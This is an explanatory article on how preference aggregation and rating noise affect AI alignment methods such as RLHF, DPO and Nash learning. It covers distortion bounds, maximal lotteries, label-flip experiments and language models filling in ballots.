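Suppose everyone reports their preferences without error. *Object* wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, so its win rates add up to 1.2. *Warn* wins 40% against *Object* and 90% against *Persuade*, which add up to 1.3. The fitted reward of *Warn* is 0.15 higher than that of *Object*, so the model predicts that people choose *Warn* over *Object* 54% of the time, although 60% choose *Object*. RLHF would train the AI to give *Warn*, which has less than half the average utility of *Object*.

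The fitted reward model ranks answers by average utility if each answer's value varies around its average in the same way, independently of the other answers. Ordinary random error of the same size on every answer has this form, so with enough data it doesn't change the ranking. Distortions come from *hidden context*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a report but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or how they understood the question.

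They tested a case of this on data from Anthropic in which some labels record the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion so that the reward models couldn't infer the criterion from the request. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to requests designed to trick an AI into causing harm. A model trained on harmlessness labels gave the harmful answer the higher reward in 3.7% of pairs, and a model trained on both kinds of labels did so in 25.1%. The researchers reduced the latter rate to 13.4% by predicting a range of utilities for each answer and scoring the answer by the low end of that range. Raters who interpreted one criterion in two ways without saying so would produce a similar mixture of labels.

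### How random choices reveal strength of preference

Error-free comparisons can't identify the answer with the highest average utility, however many a developer collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with two populations in which everyone values one answer at 0. In the first population, half of the people value the other answer at 3 and half at −1, so it averages 1. In the second, the values are 1 and −3, so it averages −1. Both populations split evenly between the two answers, so no method that uses only comparisons can tell them apart.

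Random error can raise average utility if people make more mistakes when they care less. In the earlier example, 51 people value *Object* at 0.6 and *Warn* at 0.5, and 49 value *Object* at 0 and *Warn* at 1. With accurate reports, *Object* wins and average utility is 0.31. Suppose instead that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to their own utilities multiplied by a constant $b$ of 5. The 51 people then report *Object* only 62% of the time because they barely prefer it, while the 49, who care a great deal, report *Warn* 99.3% of the time. *Object* receives 32% of the reports, so *Warn* wins and average utility rises to 0.75.

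Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) base their analysis in *Distortion of AI Alignment* on this effect. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and these utilities can differ between people in any way. The developer draws people at random, shows each person one or more random pairs of answers, and records their choices, which follow this formula. Gölz et al. call $b$ the temperature, although a higher $b$ makes choices less random.

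The *distortion* of a method is the worst-case ratio

$$\frac{\text{highest average utility that any choice could achieve}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}},$$

taken over all possible populations as the number of comparisons grows without limit. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best result, and a distortion of 2 that it can lose up to half of the available welfare.

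### The loss that no method can avoid

If the chance of a choice rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, counting wins would amount to adding up utilities. But the formula gives an S-shaped curve, which is steepest where the two utilities are equal and flattens out as they move apart. For $b=5$, Gölz and colleagues' bound on the curve becomes

$$p(x \succ y)-\tfrac12\;\le\;1.25\,U(x)-0.493\,U(y),$$

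where $p$ is the share of reports that favour $x$ and $U$ is average utility. The 1.25 is the slope of the curve in the middle ($b/4$), and the 0.493 is the total rise from no difference in utility to the largest possible one. A given amount of utility can therefore earn about 2.5 times as many votes when it is spread thinly over many people as when a few people have it all.

This ratio is also the smallest distortion that any method can guarantee when each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers:

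$$\frac{b}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-b}}{1-e^{-b}}.$$

The proof uses a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With $b=5$, let 2.5% of people value *Object* at 1 and all other answers at 0, while the remaining 97.5% value *Object* at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. *Object* has an average utility of 0.025 and the others just under 0.01. The few strong votes for *Object* almost exactly balance everyone else's slight preference for the other answers, so the data look like coin tosses and a method can pick *Object* only by luck.

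The stakes in this example are tiny, although a ratio makes them look large. But the same construction also works when about 42% of people value only *Object* and the rest value the other answers at 0.35. *Object* then averages 0.42 and the others 0.20, so choosing another answer over *Object* loses 0.22, a substantial amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

| $b$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF, no drift limit |
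| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues suggest a $b$ of about 4.6, which corresponds to a 1% chance of choosing the worst possible answer over the best. They consider the resulting distortion of 2.34 quite reasonable for a worst case. In the easy kidney cases, people made their usual choice 99.0 to 99.6% of the time, which would put $b$ at roughly 5 or higher.

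### RLHF, DPO and Nash learning

*Nash learning from human feedback* doesn't fit a reward to each answer. It trains a language model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model. For a single request with no other constraints, this gives a maximal lottery, and its distortion is exactly the unavoidable one. The proof takes one step. The lottery wins at least half of its comparisons with the best answer, so for $b=5$ the inequality above gives

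$$0\le 1.25\,U(\text{lottery})-0.493\,U(\text{best}),$$

and the best answer can have at most 2.53 times the lottery's average utility.

The Borda count requires applying the same inequality twice, because its winner has beaten the average opponent but may never have beaten the best answer. Applying it twice squares the bound. Borda's true distortion lies between the two bounds. It is always strictly higher than that of Nash learning, and for large $b$ it is at least about twice as high.

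Developers also limit how far training may move a language model from its starting point, usually with a penalty based on a measure called KL divergence. RLHF can do far worse under such a limit. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion in this analysis.

An example with $b=5$ shows why. Suppose 97% of people value *Warn* at 1, *Object* at 0.2 and *Persuade* at 0, while the other 3% value only *Persuade*, at 1. The starting model gives *Object* and *Persuade* about half the time each and almost never gives *Warn*. Under the limit, training can make the model always give *Object* or always give *Persuade*, but it can't make *Warn* common. Training should choose *Object*, because its average utility is 0.194, compared with 0.03 for *Persuade*. *Object* is also favoured in 71% of direct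 comparisons between the two.

But suppose the dataset pairs *Object* and *Persuade* each with *Warn* 200 times as often as with each other. *Object* wins 3.2% of its comparisons with *Warn*, while *Persuade* wins 3.6% because its few supporters choose it almost every time. These comparisons dominate the fit, so *Persuade* gets the higher reward and RLHF loses a factor of 6.5 in average welfare. Nash learning would choose *Object*, because it beats *Persuade* and that is the only comparison that matters under the limit.

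| Method | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about $b$ for large $b$, at most on the order of $b^2$ | Can grow exponentially with $b$, or without any bound |
| Nash learning | About $b/2$ for large $b$ | About $b/2$ for large $b$ |
| Best possible guarantee | About $b/2$ for large $b$ | About $b/2$ for large $b$ |

The unbounded case requires the developer to choose the two answers in a pair jointly, making some pairings much more common than others. Gölz and colleagues worry about this for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models that fits a Bradley-Terry model and is designed to show new and highly ranked models more often. The exponential case requires a dataset whose mix of answers differs greatly from what the starting model produces. If the comparisons come from the starting model itself, nobody yet knows whether RLHF can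 perform this badly.

In practice, developers penalize drift instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Halpern and colleagues explain that Nash learning keeps its guarantee in this case, relative to models that drift no further than the trained model did. If the penalty is very strong, the guarantee means little, because the trained model barely drifts and is compared only with models nearly identical to it.

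### What the bounds assume

The guarantees depend on choices following the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same $b$ for everyone. The kidney studies support the general shape of the formula, but errors from misclicks or misread instructions are unrelated to how strongly a person prefers one option to the other.

The assumption that everyone is equally noisy is harder to defend. In the example with 51 and 49 people, suppose the 51 with a mild preference for *Object* are very consistent ($b=20$) and the 49 who badly want *Warn* are careless ($b=1$). *Object* then receives 58% of the reports and wins. Counting noisy votes gives extra weight to consistent people, so the totals reflect strength of preference only if everyone is equally prone to error.

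The bounds also describe the case of unlimited data. With only $n$ comparisons, the guaranteed average utility is lower by an amount that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. This amount is larger when the developer rarely shows some of the answers.

Distortion in actual populations can be much lower than in the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, took the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, generated one comparison per person from them, and measured the resulting welfare on held-out ratings. They calculated distortion separately for six overlapping groups, one of which included everyone. For Nash learning, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.27 at $b=4$, where the bound for the whole population is 2.07. With error-free comparisons it averaged 1.28, although the theory gives no guarantee in that case.

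Coffee is a mild test, because even serving a coffee at random gave the worst group a distortion of only 1.12. Worst-group distortion was higher under Nash learning, which raised average welfare for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. It was 1.08 under Brodkey and colleagues' method, which serves different options to different groups. When they repeated the study with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", rated by a language model playing sixteen kinds of people, worst-group distortion was 1.07 under their method and 1.36 under Nash learning.

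### How one slip changes a maximal lottery

The maximal lottery, the rule with the best welfare guarantee, is also one of the most sensitive to error. Suppose 1,001 people vote on the three answers, and *Object* beats *Warn*, *Warn* beats *Persuade* and *Persuade* beats *Object*, each by 501 to 500. Because the majorities form a cycle with equal margins, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability of one third.

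Now one person who truly ranks *Warn* first, *Persuade* second and *Object* last accidentally swaps the last two. *Object* then beats *Persuade* by 501 to 500. It wins both of its contests, so the lottery chooses it with certainty.

Wide margins protect against a slip like this, but the lottery can still change abruptly when the mix of people changes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of users, English and Spanish speakers, and within each group every contest splits 80 to 20. In our labels, the English speakers rank *Object* first, *Warn* second and *Persuade* third, while the Spanish speakers' preferences form the cycle above. If Spanish speakers make up slightly less than half of the data, the lottery always picks *Object*. If they make up slightly more than half, it gives *Object* and *Persuade* a probability of almost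 one half each and *Warn* a probability close to zero.

The outcome also depends on which options are listed. In an example from *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026), an option that loses 2 to 1 has no chance of winning, but adding a third option that creates a cycle raises the losing option's chance to one third.

Khalaf and colleagues propose *robust lotteries*, which maximise the worst result over a range of plausible margins. For the two language groups, the robust lottery gives *Object* two thirds of the probability and *Warn* one third. Whichever group is the right one, this lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons against any answer. Always choosing *Object* could win as few as 20%, and choosing evenly among the three answers as few as 30%. The researchers developed the method for differences between groups, but it can also cover uncertainty from measurement error. On votes from the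 same public leaderboard, split by language, the ordinary lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one spread its probability over four models.

A lottery's probabilities can jump without a large loss of welfare. If every recorded share is within one percentage point of the true one, a lottery based on the recorded shares may lose to the best answer, but by no more than 51 to 49. At $b=5$, this lowers the guaranteed average utility by at most 0.008. In the cycle of 501 to 500, the lotteries before and after the slip have almost the same guarantee, even though they treat the supporters of *Warn* and *Persuade* very differently.

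### Taking a majority label before fitting

When several people have judged the same pair, a developer can replace their reports with a single majority label before fitting the reward model. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, show that this turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule. The equation for the best fit still holds, but each $p(a,c)$ is now 0 or 1, so an answer's total is the number of contests it wins. In the example with average utilities of 6, 2.8 and 2, *Object* wins two contests, *Warn* one and *Persuade* none, so the reward model now ranks them in order of average utility.

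Counting only the majority winner of each pair, as Copeland's rule does, reduces error within a pair. If each person picks the better answer 73% of the time, the majority of five is right 87% of the time. But the remaining errors have a larger effect on an answer's total. When error turns a 51 to 49 win into a 49 to 51 loss, the answer's Borda total falls by 0.02 wins, while its Copeland total falls by a whole win. Kahng and colleagues also proved that random error can reverse clear majorities under a family of rules that includes Copeland's.

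Majority labels discard the information about preference strength that noisy choices contain, but they still allow a welfare guarantee. If there are no ties, the Copeland winner either beats the best answer or beats another answer that beats the best one. Applying the inequality for $b=5$ once or twice shows that the best answer has at most 6.4 times the winner's average utility, which is the same as the upper bound for Borda.

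Xiao and colleagues also offer an explanation for why RLHF works well in practice. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the recorded share of people preferring an answer is always 0 or 1, and a fitted reward model ranks an answer first if it wins all its comparisons. This holds for the recorded labels, but a single label is a poor guide to what most people want. Suppose 60% of people prefer *Object* to each of the other two answers. With one label per pair from different people, *Object* wins both comparisons only 36% of the time. With the majority of 101 labels per pair, it wins both about 96% of the time.

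### Errors in near-unanimous comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model converts the share of choices favoring one option over another into a difference in reward by taking the log of the odds, which changes quickly near 0% and 100%. Moving the share from 50% to 51% changes the difference in reward by 0.04, while moving it from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.7.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how this affects pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose people choose $i$ over $k$ 99% of the time and $k$ over $j$ 2% of the time. A reward model that learns the 99% as 98.01% predicts that people choose $i$ over $j$ 50% of the time. For a model that learns it as 99.99%, the paper gives a prediction of 96%, but its formula yields 99.5%.

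Ordinary label errors have similar effects. Suppose people choose *Object* over *Persuade* 99.9% of the time and *Warn* over *Persuade* 99% of the time, but nobody compares *Object* with *Warn* directly. The model predicts that 91% would choose *Object* over *Warn*. If 1% of all labels flip at random, the prediction falls to 65%. If 2% flip in the comparisons of *Object* with *Persuade* and none flip in the others, it falls to 32%, and *Warn* gets the higher reward. Direct comparisons of *Object* with *Warn* would have revealed the mistake.

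When the developer compares all pairs equally often, this sensitivity affects the size of the rewards much more than their order. The order depends on total wins, and a flipped label changes those totals by the same amount whichever pair it affects. But real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and RLHF with a drift limit also uses the size of the rewards, because it balances the gain from a better answer against a penalty for moving further from the starting model.

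### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

So far the reward model could give each answer any reward. A real one computes the reward from features of the text, which restricts the rewards it can give. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that, under this restriction, a model trained to minimise the usual loss can rank one answer above another that every voter prefers.

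Their smallest example has a single voter who makes no errors. The reward is a weighted sum of an answer's firmness and courtesy, with a cap on the size of the weights, and the voter cares ten times as much about courtesy. Answer A is much firmer than answer B. Answer C is very slightly less firm than B and very slightly more courteous, so the voter prefers C to B. Two of the three comparisons involve the large difference in firmness, and getting those two right by a wide margin reduces the loss most, so the fit puts nearly all the weight on firmness and ranks C below B.

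With several voters, disagreement keeps the weights small without an explicit cap. When people disagree about a pair, the data contain labels in both directions, and a large difference in reward incurs a large loss on every label that goes the other way. Random error also produces contradictory labels, so it could probably keep the weights small even when people agree completely.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network with one hidden layer. For weighted sums, they recover the guarantee under the idealised conditions that the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the two answers always differ by the same amount. Even then, the model can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. These results suggest that developers should pay attention to which pairs they show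 people, since collecting more labels for a lopsided set of pairs would not fix the failure.

### When error improves the result

The rule with the best welfare guarantee does poorly at keeping its noise-free result:

| Rule | Keeping its noise-free result | Distortion at $b=5$, no drift limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda count (RLHF) | Reliable in a large group if the lead is large | Above 2.5, at most 6.4 |
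| Copeland (majority labels) | Mallows noise can reverse clear majorities | At most 6.4 |
| Maximal lotteries (Nash learning) | Probabilities can jump when one majority reverses | 2.5 |

The two columns measure different things, so a change that counts against a rule in the first column can leave people better off. In the example with 51 and 49 people, all three rules amount to majority rule, and noisy choices change the winner from *Object* to *Warn* under each of them. This change is a failure by the noise-free standard, but it more than doubles average utility.

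The formula for the unavoidable distortion has the same implication. The distortion rises with $b$, so the guarantee weakens as people's choices become more reliable. With no randomness, the guarantee disappears, because error-free comparisons contain no information about how strong people's preferences are.

A developer who tries to clean the data can therefore make the result worse. Suppose each of the 100 people compares *Object* and *Warn* 101 times, with $b=5$, and the developer keeps only each person's more frequent answer. Each of the 51 people who slightly prefer *Object* now has a 99.4% chance of being recorded as preferring it. *Object* receives an expected 50.7% of the votes, so it will usually win even though it is the worse answer. If the developer counts all 10,100 answers instead, *Warn* still wins with 68% of them.

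The repeated answers are even more useful if the developer records who gave them. Someone who picks *Object* 62% of the time has a weaker preference than someone who picks *Warn* 99% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts both figures into differences in utility. Gölz and colleagues note that their limit for all methods applies only when each person makes one comparison, and that an elaborate rule could exploit the links between one person's answers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) starts from estimates of each person's utilities and shows how to find the AI behaviour with the highest average welfare, including versions that cap the harm to any person or group. It leaves aside the error in those estimates, which could matter a great deal because each person's utilities are measured relative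 to the randomness in that person's own answers. As a result, an inconsistent rater with strong preferences can look the same as a consistent rater with weak ones.

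## Simulations and experiments that add noise on purpose

In a real dataset, a developer can rarely tell a mistaken report from an unusual preference. Researchers avoid this problem by taking reports they treat as correct, altering a known share of them, and measuring how much the result changes. In AI training, they usually flip some of the labels, so that the answer a rater rejected is recorded as the one they preferred.

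### Random flips

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset whose labels come from an AI model's scores. They flipped 10, 20 or 30% of the labels at random. A separate reward model then compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 requests with those of a model trained on the original labels. The win rate was 45.9% with 10% of the labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean that the flips did no harm.

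With enough comparisons of every pair, randomly flipping labels leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but shrinks the differences in reward. If 95% of people prefer an answer and 30% of labels flip, the recorded share is 68%, and the fitted difference in reward shrinks to about a quarter of its true size. DPO balances reward against drift from the starting model, so the model learns less when the differences are smaller. With only one label per pair, it may also learn the mistakes in individual labels.

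In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) observed this shrinkage in two reward models trained on 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels, the smaller model's accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap in reward between the preferred and rejected answers halved at a flip rate of about 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Wu considers this hidden damage because developers usually check only accuracy. Some shrinkage is appropriate, though, because a model should be less sure when its labels are less reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap for mild preferences halves at a flip rate of 25%, which is between the rates Wu measured for the two models.

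With 10% of labels flipped, the smaller model was almost as accurate as before but made different mistakes. It reversed its order on 11.3% of the test pairs, while its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 requests, and scored the picks with the model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as the flip rate rose and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. Yet every reward model, including the one trained at the 50% flip rate, gave its picks steadily higher scores as the number of candidates grew. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and it could not be detected from the reward models' own scores.

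### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows that a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong, a small change to the loss removes the bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \epsilon\,L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\epsilon},$$

where $L$ is the ordinary DPO loss. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each label counts 1.33 times and its reverse counts −0.33 times. Add this up over 80 correct labels and 20 flipped ones, and the total is exactly what 100 correct labels would have contributed. The correction has a cost, because each label now carries more weight and chance variation increases.

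Label smoothing, an older remedy, adds a little of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. Two newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) compares each label with the current preference of the model being trained. If the two strongly conflict, it trains partly on the reversed label, and if the model has no clear preference, it treats the pair partly as a tie. RW-DPO, by Luo and colleagues, keeps a label at full weight unless the model's preference clearly contradicts it.

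Luo and colleagues compared all four and gave the first two the true flip rate. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels.

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
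| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

The corrected loss reversed part of the damage, and label smoothing made it worse. The last two methods did better with 30% of the labels flipped than DPO did with none. Both also beat DPO when no labels were flipped, so some of their advantage is unrelated to the flips, and the comparison doesn't show that random flips are a solved problem.

Luo and colleagues also measured how much of each method's correction went to flipped pairs. In PLC-DPO, these pairs received 10%, 20% and 30% of the total correction at the three flip rates, no more than random selection would have given them. In RW-DPO, they received 26 to 51%, yet the two methods had nearly the same win rates. Finding the wrong labels therefore can't be the main reason both did well, and the main reason remains unclear.

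Cho and colleagues report higher win rates for PLC-DPO in their own test, between 62% and 71% with 5% to 30% of the labels flipped. They used a single training run and only 80 requests, so chance alone moves each figure by five or six points. One rival method even did better with 20% of the labels flipped than with 5%.

Outside an experiment, the developer doesn't know the flip rate. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that flip rates generally can't be identified from noisy feedback alone when they vary from sample to sample, and its method assumes a few clean labels are available. Individual errors are even harder to find. Luo and colleagues consider a developer who knows exactly how strong each true preference is and has one label per pair, which is as likely to be flipped as not. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the answer they value less 27% of the time when the utilities differ by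 one unit, and even the best possible test for a flip is wrong equally often. Errors are therefore hardest to detect on close calls, where people make most of them.

### Removing suspect labels or reversing them

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four existing datasets, without adding any noise. The method that did best overall removes a pair if most of six public reward models disagree with its label. In the main experiment, this raised the average score of the trained model's answers on all four datasets. On a safety dataset, the score rose from 6.3 to 8.5. Reversing the suspect labels instead of removing them lowered the score to 3.2.

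They read 50 of the suspect pairs in another dataset to see why reversing labels failed. Many of the requests were greetings or vague questions that drew generic or invented answers, so neither label was worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues had found the same kind of material among the inconsistent ratings in PRISM.

A committee of reward models chose which labels to remove, and another reward model scored the results. AI judges tend to share errors, so part of the improvement may only reflect agreement between the models. The committee would also remove the label of a careful rater with an unusual taste, and nobody asked the original raters whether they stood by their choices.

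Low-information labels may model non-attitudes better than flipped ones. Cho and colleagues tested the effect of such labels by replacing up to 30% of their training pairs with pairs of answers that had equal scores. As the share of ties rose to 30%, their method's win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%. DPO must learn a preference from every pair, including ties.

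### Directional flips

The damage depends on which labels flip as well as how many. Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of pairs and, in a separate run, on the clearest 30%. Reversing the close pairs changed the smaller model's order on 40% of test pairs, almost as many as the 44% when half of all labels flipped at random. Reversing the clear pairs changed only 23%. Wu explains that close pairs contribute most to what a reward model learns.

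People make more mistakes on close pairs, but flipping every close pair, as this experiment does, is much harsher than ordinary error. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each label on a close pair is still more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment, all of these labels train the model toward the opposite of what people prefer.

A more realistic directional error favours one kind of answer. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares random flips with length-dependent flips that teach the model to prefer shorter answers, using a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each method ordered correctly. Dr. DPO is a variant of DPO designed to withstand noisy labels.

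| Labels flipped | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 |

Flipping 10% of labels by length lowered DPO's accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Dr. DPO held up when 10% of labels were flipped by length, but with more flips its accuracy fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. DPO's accuracy sometimes rises as more labels are flipped, so differences of two or three points probably mean little, but the gap between the two kinds of flip is much larger.

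A simulation by Luo and colleagues shows why correcting for an overall error rate doesn't help here. They gave each feature of an answer a known true weight and measured the angle between the true and estimated weights. Averaged over flip rates from 10 to 40%, DPO's estimate was about 22 degrees off when flips were random and 34 degrees off when they depended on an irrelevant feature. Correcting the loss for the overall error rate brought the size of the weights closer to the truth but left both angles almost unchanged. Similarly, such a correction never changed the winner in the choice between two options. The best method in the simulation was still 32 degrees off when flips depended on the irrelevant feature.

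Modelling the cause of the flips can work much better. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) flipped the labels of pairs that had certain features, such as particular lengths. With 40% of labels flipped, the accuracy of a one-billion-parameter model fell from 68.2% to 51.9% under DPO and from 70.1% to 47.7% under the corrected loss. The paper's new loss, which uses the lengths of the two answers to estimate the chance that their label was flipped, kept accuracy at 70.8%.

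This success depended partly on the set-up, because the researchers used one logistic model to create the flips and another to undo them, although the second had fewer features. A developer with real data has to guess what causes the errors, and could mistake a real preference for short answers for an error.

Some systematic shifts in ratings do little harm. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on accurate ratings scored 0.843 on a standard benchmark, and models trained on shifted ratings scored between 0.808 and 0.846. The shifts probably rarely changed which of two answers was preferred.

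### How closely artificial errors resemble real ones

Flip rates of 10 to 30% are plausible. In the small retest of judgments about personalised AI answers, people repeated their earlier choice 68% of the time. If each report is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the other, two reports agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, which equals 68% when $e$ is 20%.

Random flips are a less plausible pattern of error, because they affect easy and difficult pairs equally. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) instead uses Bradley-Terry noise, which puts most errors on close pairs. The noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, but the results still followed the same trend as without noise, with a slightly looser fit. The paper's theory predicts that trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons. This result is more encouraging than those of most random-flip experiments,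 although it assumes that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

The original labels also contain errors. According to Wu, the researchers who built Anthropic's dataset agreed with their raters only 63% of the time. If a quarter of the labels are already wrong and an experiment flips 20% at random, 35% are wrong afterwards. The experiment measures the effect of the added noise. A test on held-out labels from the same dataset also counts a model as wrong when it disagrees with a mistaken rater.

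People may not notice when their own labels are wrong. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain some of their choices. On four of the 20 pairs, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 cases, and some praised the answer they had rejected. This suggests that asking raters to justify their choices is a poor way to catch flipped labels. It doesn't prove that participants had no preference, because the page showed only one answer and they may have remembered the pair poorly.

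Experiments with artificial noise are more convincing when a method fails than when it succeeds. If a loss function can't handle a simple bias toward short answers that the researchers added themselves, a developer has little reason to trust it with an unknown bias. Success on randomly flipped labels shows only that the method can handle errors that favour no option, and only where each pair has a correct label to recover.

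### Language models that vote for people

Researchers can replace people's votes with predictions instead of flipping labels, then compare the results. In 2023, the Swiss city of Aarau let residents vote on how to spend part of its budget. For *Generative AI voting*, Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024) gave language models descriptions of individual voters, including their background, political interests and views on projects, and asked the models to fill in the ballots. They did the same for a survey before the vote and for the US national elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020.

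The models matched people's choices in 84.5% of comparisons for the US elections, 28.0% for the survey and 5.7% for the actual vote in Aarau. These figures are not directly comparable, because random guessing would match half of the choices between two candidates but far fewer choices among many projects. The models' own choices were also less consistent than people's. When the ballot format changed, people made the same choices 97.1% of the time, while GPT-4o mini did so 74.3% of the time.

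The combined results were much closer to the real ones, especially under proportional rules. The usual budgeting rule, *utilitarian greedy*, funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out. *Equal shares*, which Aarau used, splits the budget equally among voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. Under equal shares and Phragmén's rule, which is also proportional, the AI ballots reproduced 69.9% of the collective comparisons. Majumdar and colleagues report this as 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

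Part of this gap comes from the measure. Equal shares tends to fund many cheap projects, and a longer list of winners gives more chances for a match. When the researchers counted only as many winners as the greedy rule had chosen, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

The rest may come from how the rules treat expensive projects. Suppose 100 voters share a budget of €100,000. A park and a bridge cost €60,000 each and have 41 and 40 supporters. Five small projects cost €10,000 each, and each is supported by a different 20 voters. The greedy rule funds the park and four small projects, but if prediction errors take two votes from the park, it funds the bridge instead. Under equal shares, the park's supporters have only €41,000 and the bridge's only €40,000, so neither project wins. All five small projects win with or without the errors. The result is stable because the close contest between the two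 expensive projects no longer affects it, but people who wanted either one may not consider this an improvement.

Agreement on the winners also doesn't mean the models represented individual voters well. A model that filled in every ballot with the city's most popular projects would match few voters but might still produce many of the right winners.

Majumdar and colleagues also studied missing votes. They used surveys to identify people who might abstain because of low digital skills, low political engagement or distrust of institutions. Each reason applied to between 27% and 48% of voters. AI stand-ins did more to restore the full-turnout result when they replaced these people than when they replaced arbitrary voters, particularly under the proportional rules. Abstention by a distinctive group shifts the result in one direction, so even an inaccurate substitute can reduce that shift.

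### Choosing the rule that gives the most consistent result

Simulations like those of Heilman and of Kahng and colleagues compare voting rules on invented voters, so the results depend on how the researchers invent those voters. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) propose using the real ballots to choose the rule. They divide the voters into two random groups, apply each candidate rule to both groups, and count the pairs of options that the rule's two rankings order differently. After repeating this with many random divisions, they choose the rule with the fewest disagreements on average.

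The idea came partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two panels, and each time the panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers. The method doesn't assume a common truth, but when the researchers generated ballots from a known noise model, it chose the rule that was the maximum likelihood estimator for that model.

A rule that always returned *Object* would score perfectly, as it would under the noise-free standard. Berker and colleagues exclude such rules by requiring candidate rules to treat all options alike. A rule could still rank every option as tied, so they count a tie as half a disagreement, which makes such a rule no better than random guessing.

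These safeguards don't exclude rules that ignore only some of the information. Suppose a large group ranks the three answers to the biased manager as follows:

| Share of people | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | Object | Warn | Persuade |
| 25% | Object | Persuade | Warn |
| 30% | Warn | Persuade | Object |
| 25% | Persuade | Warn | Object |

Plurality ranks *Object* first with 45%, then *Warn* with 30% and *Persuade* with 25%. Two random halves of a large group will almost always give this same ranking. Under the Borda count, *Warn* and *Persuade* tie at 1.05 points per person, ahead of *Object* with 0.90. If one half slightly favours *Warn*, the other must favour *Persuade*, so the two Borda rankings nearly always disagree. The procedure would choose plurality over Borda, even though 55% of people rank the plurality winner, *Object*, last.

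A developer can prevent this by excluding plurality from the candidate rules, and Berker and colleagues intend the method for choosing among rules that are already acceptable. But the method can't detect shared error, whichever rules it compares. If a misleading phrase affects everyone, it affects both halves, and the rankings agree on the wrong answer.

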